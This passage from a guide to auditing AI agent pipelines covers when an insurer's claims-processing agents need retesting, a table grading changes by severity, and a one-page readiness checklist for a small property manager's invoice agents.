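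In this example, the chief risk officer chooses to fix and retest. The repair takes a week, and staff can handle the claims as they do now. A limited release would make more sense if the repair needed months or depended on data that only real claims can provide.

The repaired pipeline is release candidate 8. Even if it makes no wrong payments on the 300 new claims, the insurer cannot release it yet, because the recorded results for injected faults, hostile documents and data separation are for candidate 7. The form also has a new field for the number of incidents, so the auditor has to check the handoff format again. The chief risk officer can approve the first 1,000 claims only when all eight steps have a current passing result.

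### What reopens the audit

IMDA suggests deciding in advance which events start a review. These include technical changes, such as a new model or a modified tool, as well as changes in the business, worse performance and new legal requirements. A storm season could therefore reopen the insurer's audit even if nobody has changed the agents.

IMDA grades changes as minor, material or critical. Minor ones, such as small improvements to a prompt, can have a lighter review. Material ones, such as a new model or more autonomy, may need a full governance review. Critical changes affect high-stakes decisions and may need an immediate new risk assessment. IMDA gives only a few examples, so the table extends the scheme to the claims pipeline:

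| Change | Grade | What the insurer repeats |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A reworded prompt for the assessment agent | Minor | Steps 3 to 6, mostly automated, with one person to approve the results |
| A new model for the assessment agent | Material | Steps 3 to 6, and the planted claims in step 7 |
| A new tool or permission | Material, or critical if it can move money | Step 1, then steps 3 to 6 |
| A new version of the triage agent | Material | Steps 2 to 6 and step 8 |
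| A fifth agent that looks for fraud | Material | All eight steps |
| Payments without human approval | Critical | A new risk assessment, then all eight steps |

The grade for prompts is the most debatable, because Reid and colleagues would count an agent with a reworded prompt as a new agent. Changing one sentence could remove the instruction to ask for missing documents. The insurer can accommodate both views by requiring fewer signatures for a minor change but the same automated tests. The tests can run 400 claims overnight, while a governance committee might take three weeks to meet.

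The grades can also overlap. A new model for the assessment agent is a material change, but it affects how much every claimant receives, so someone could reasonably call it critical. The insurer should decide in writing how to grade such cases before the first one comes up, because otherwise a team with a deadline may find reasons to call its own change minor.

Some changes happen without anyone editing the agents. Levy and Berger point out that an access permission can expire or a document collection can go out of date while an agent continues to produce answers. They recommend checks on a schedule as well as after known changes. The weekly test claims provide a scheduled check of the rented triage agent, and the insurer could run a few of them through the whole pipeline at the same time.

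### A shorter record for a small firm

Levy and Berger describe a large aerospace company whose legal staff had built an agent for sensitive work. When someone asked how anyone would notice if the agent stopped working correctly, and who would get the alert, nobody could answer. A small firm can answer both questions on one page.

Suppose a property manager with five employees receives 60 repair invoices a month. One agent reads each invoice, another drafts the payment, and the owner approves it. The firm could adapt the five conditions in Levy and Berger's "readiness contract" (figures invented):

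| Condition | Check | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agents can reach their sources | Open the invoice folder and the supplier list | Both open |
| The information is current | Look up three suppliers whose bank details changed this year | All three correct |
| The tools work | Draft a payment in the accounting program's test mode | Every field arrives |
| The output is complete and correct | Compare 30 old invoices with the drafts, allowing no errors | No errors |
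| Someone is responsible | Name the person who receives alerts and can switch the agents off | The office manager |

Above the table, the firm would write the agents' versions and the date it set the criteria. Below the table, it would record the owner's decision and the events after which that decision is no longer valid. It can replace the separate fields for severity and remaining risk with one sentence on the worst plausible outcome. It should keep the version, the pass criterion and the failed attempts, because without them nobody can tell what a later result of "no errors" means.

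Thirty runs without an error put the upper bound on the error rate at about 10%, or six wrong drafts a month. That rate is acceptable only because the owner compares each draft with the invoice before paying. GovTech suggests that a small organisation without a central logging system can write a new log file each day and have someone review the files every week.

Levy and Berger recommend stricter checks for agents that do recurring financial work than for informal helpers. The short version is justified here because the owner approves payments. If the owner later lets payments under $200 go out automatically, 30 invoices will no longer be enough. The firm would need about 300 clean runs, or five months of invoices, to keep wrong payments below 1%, so it would probably do better to keep the approval.
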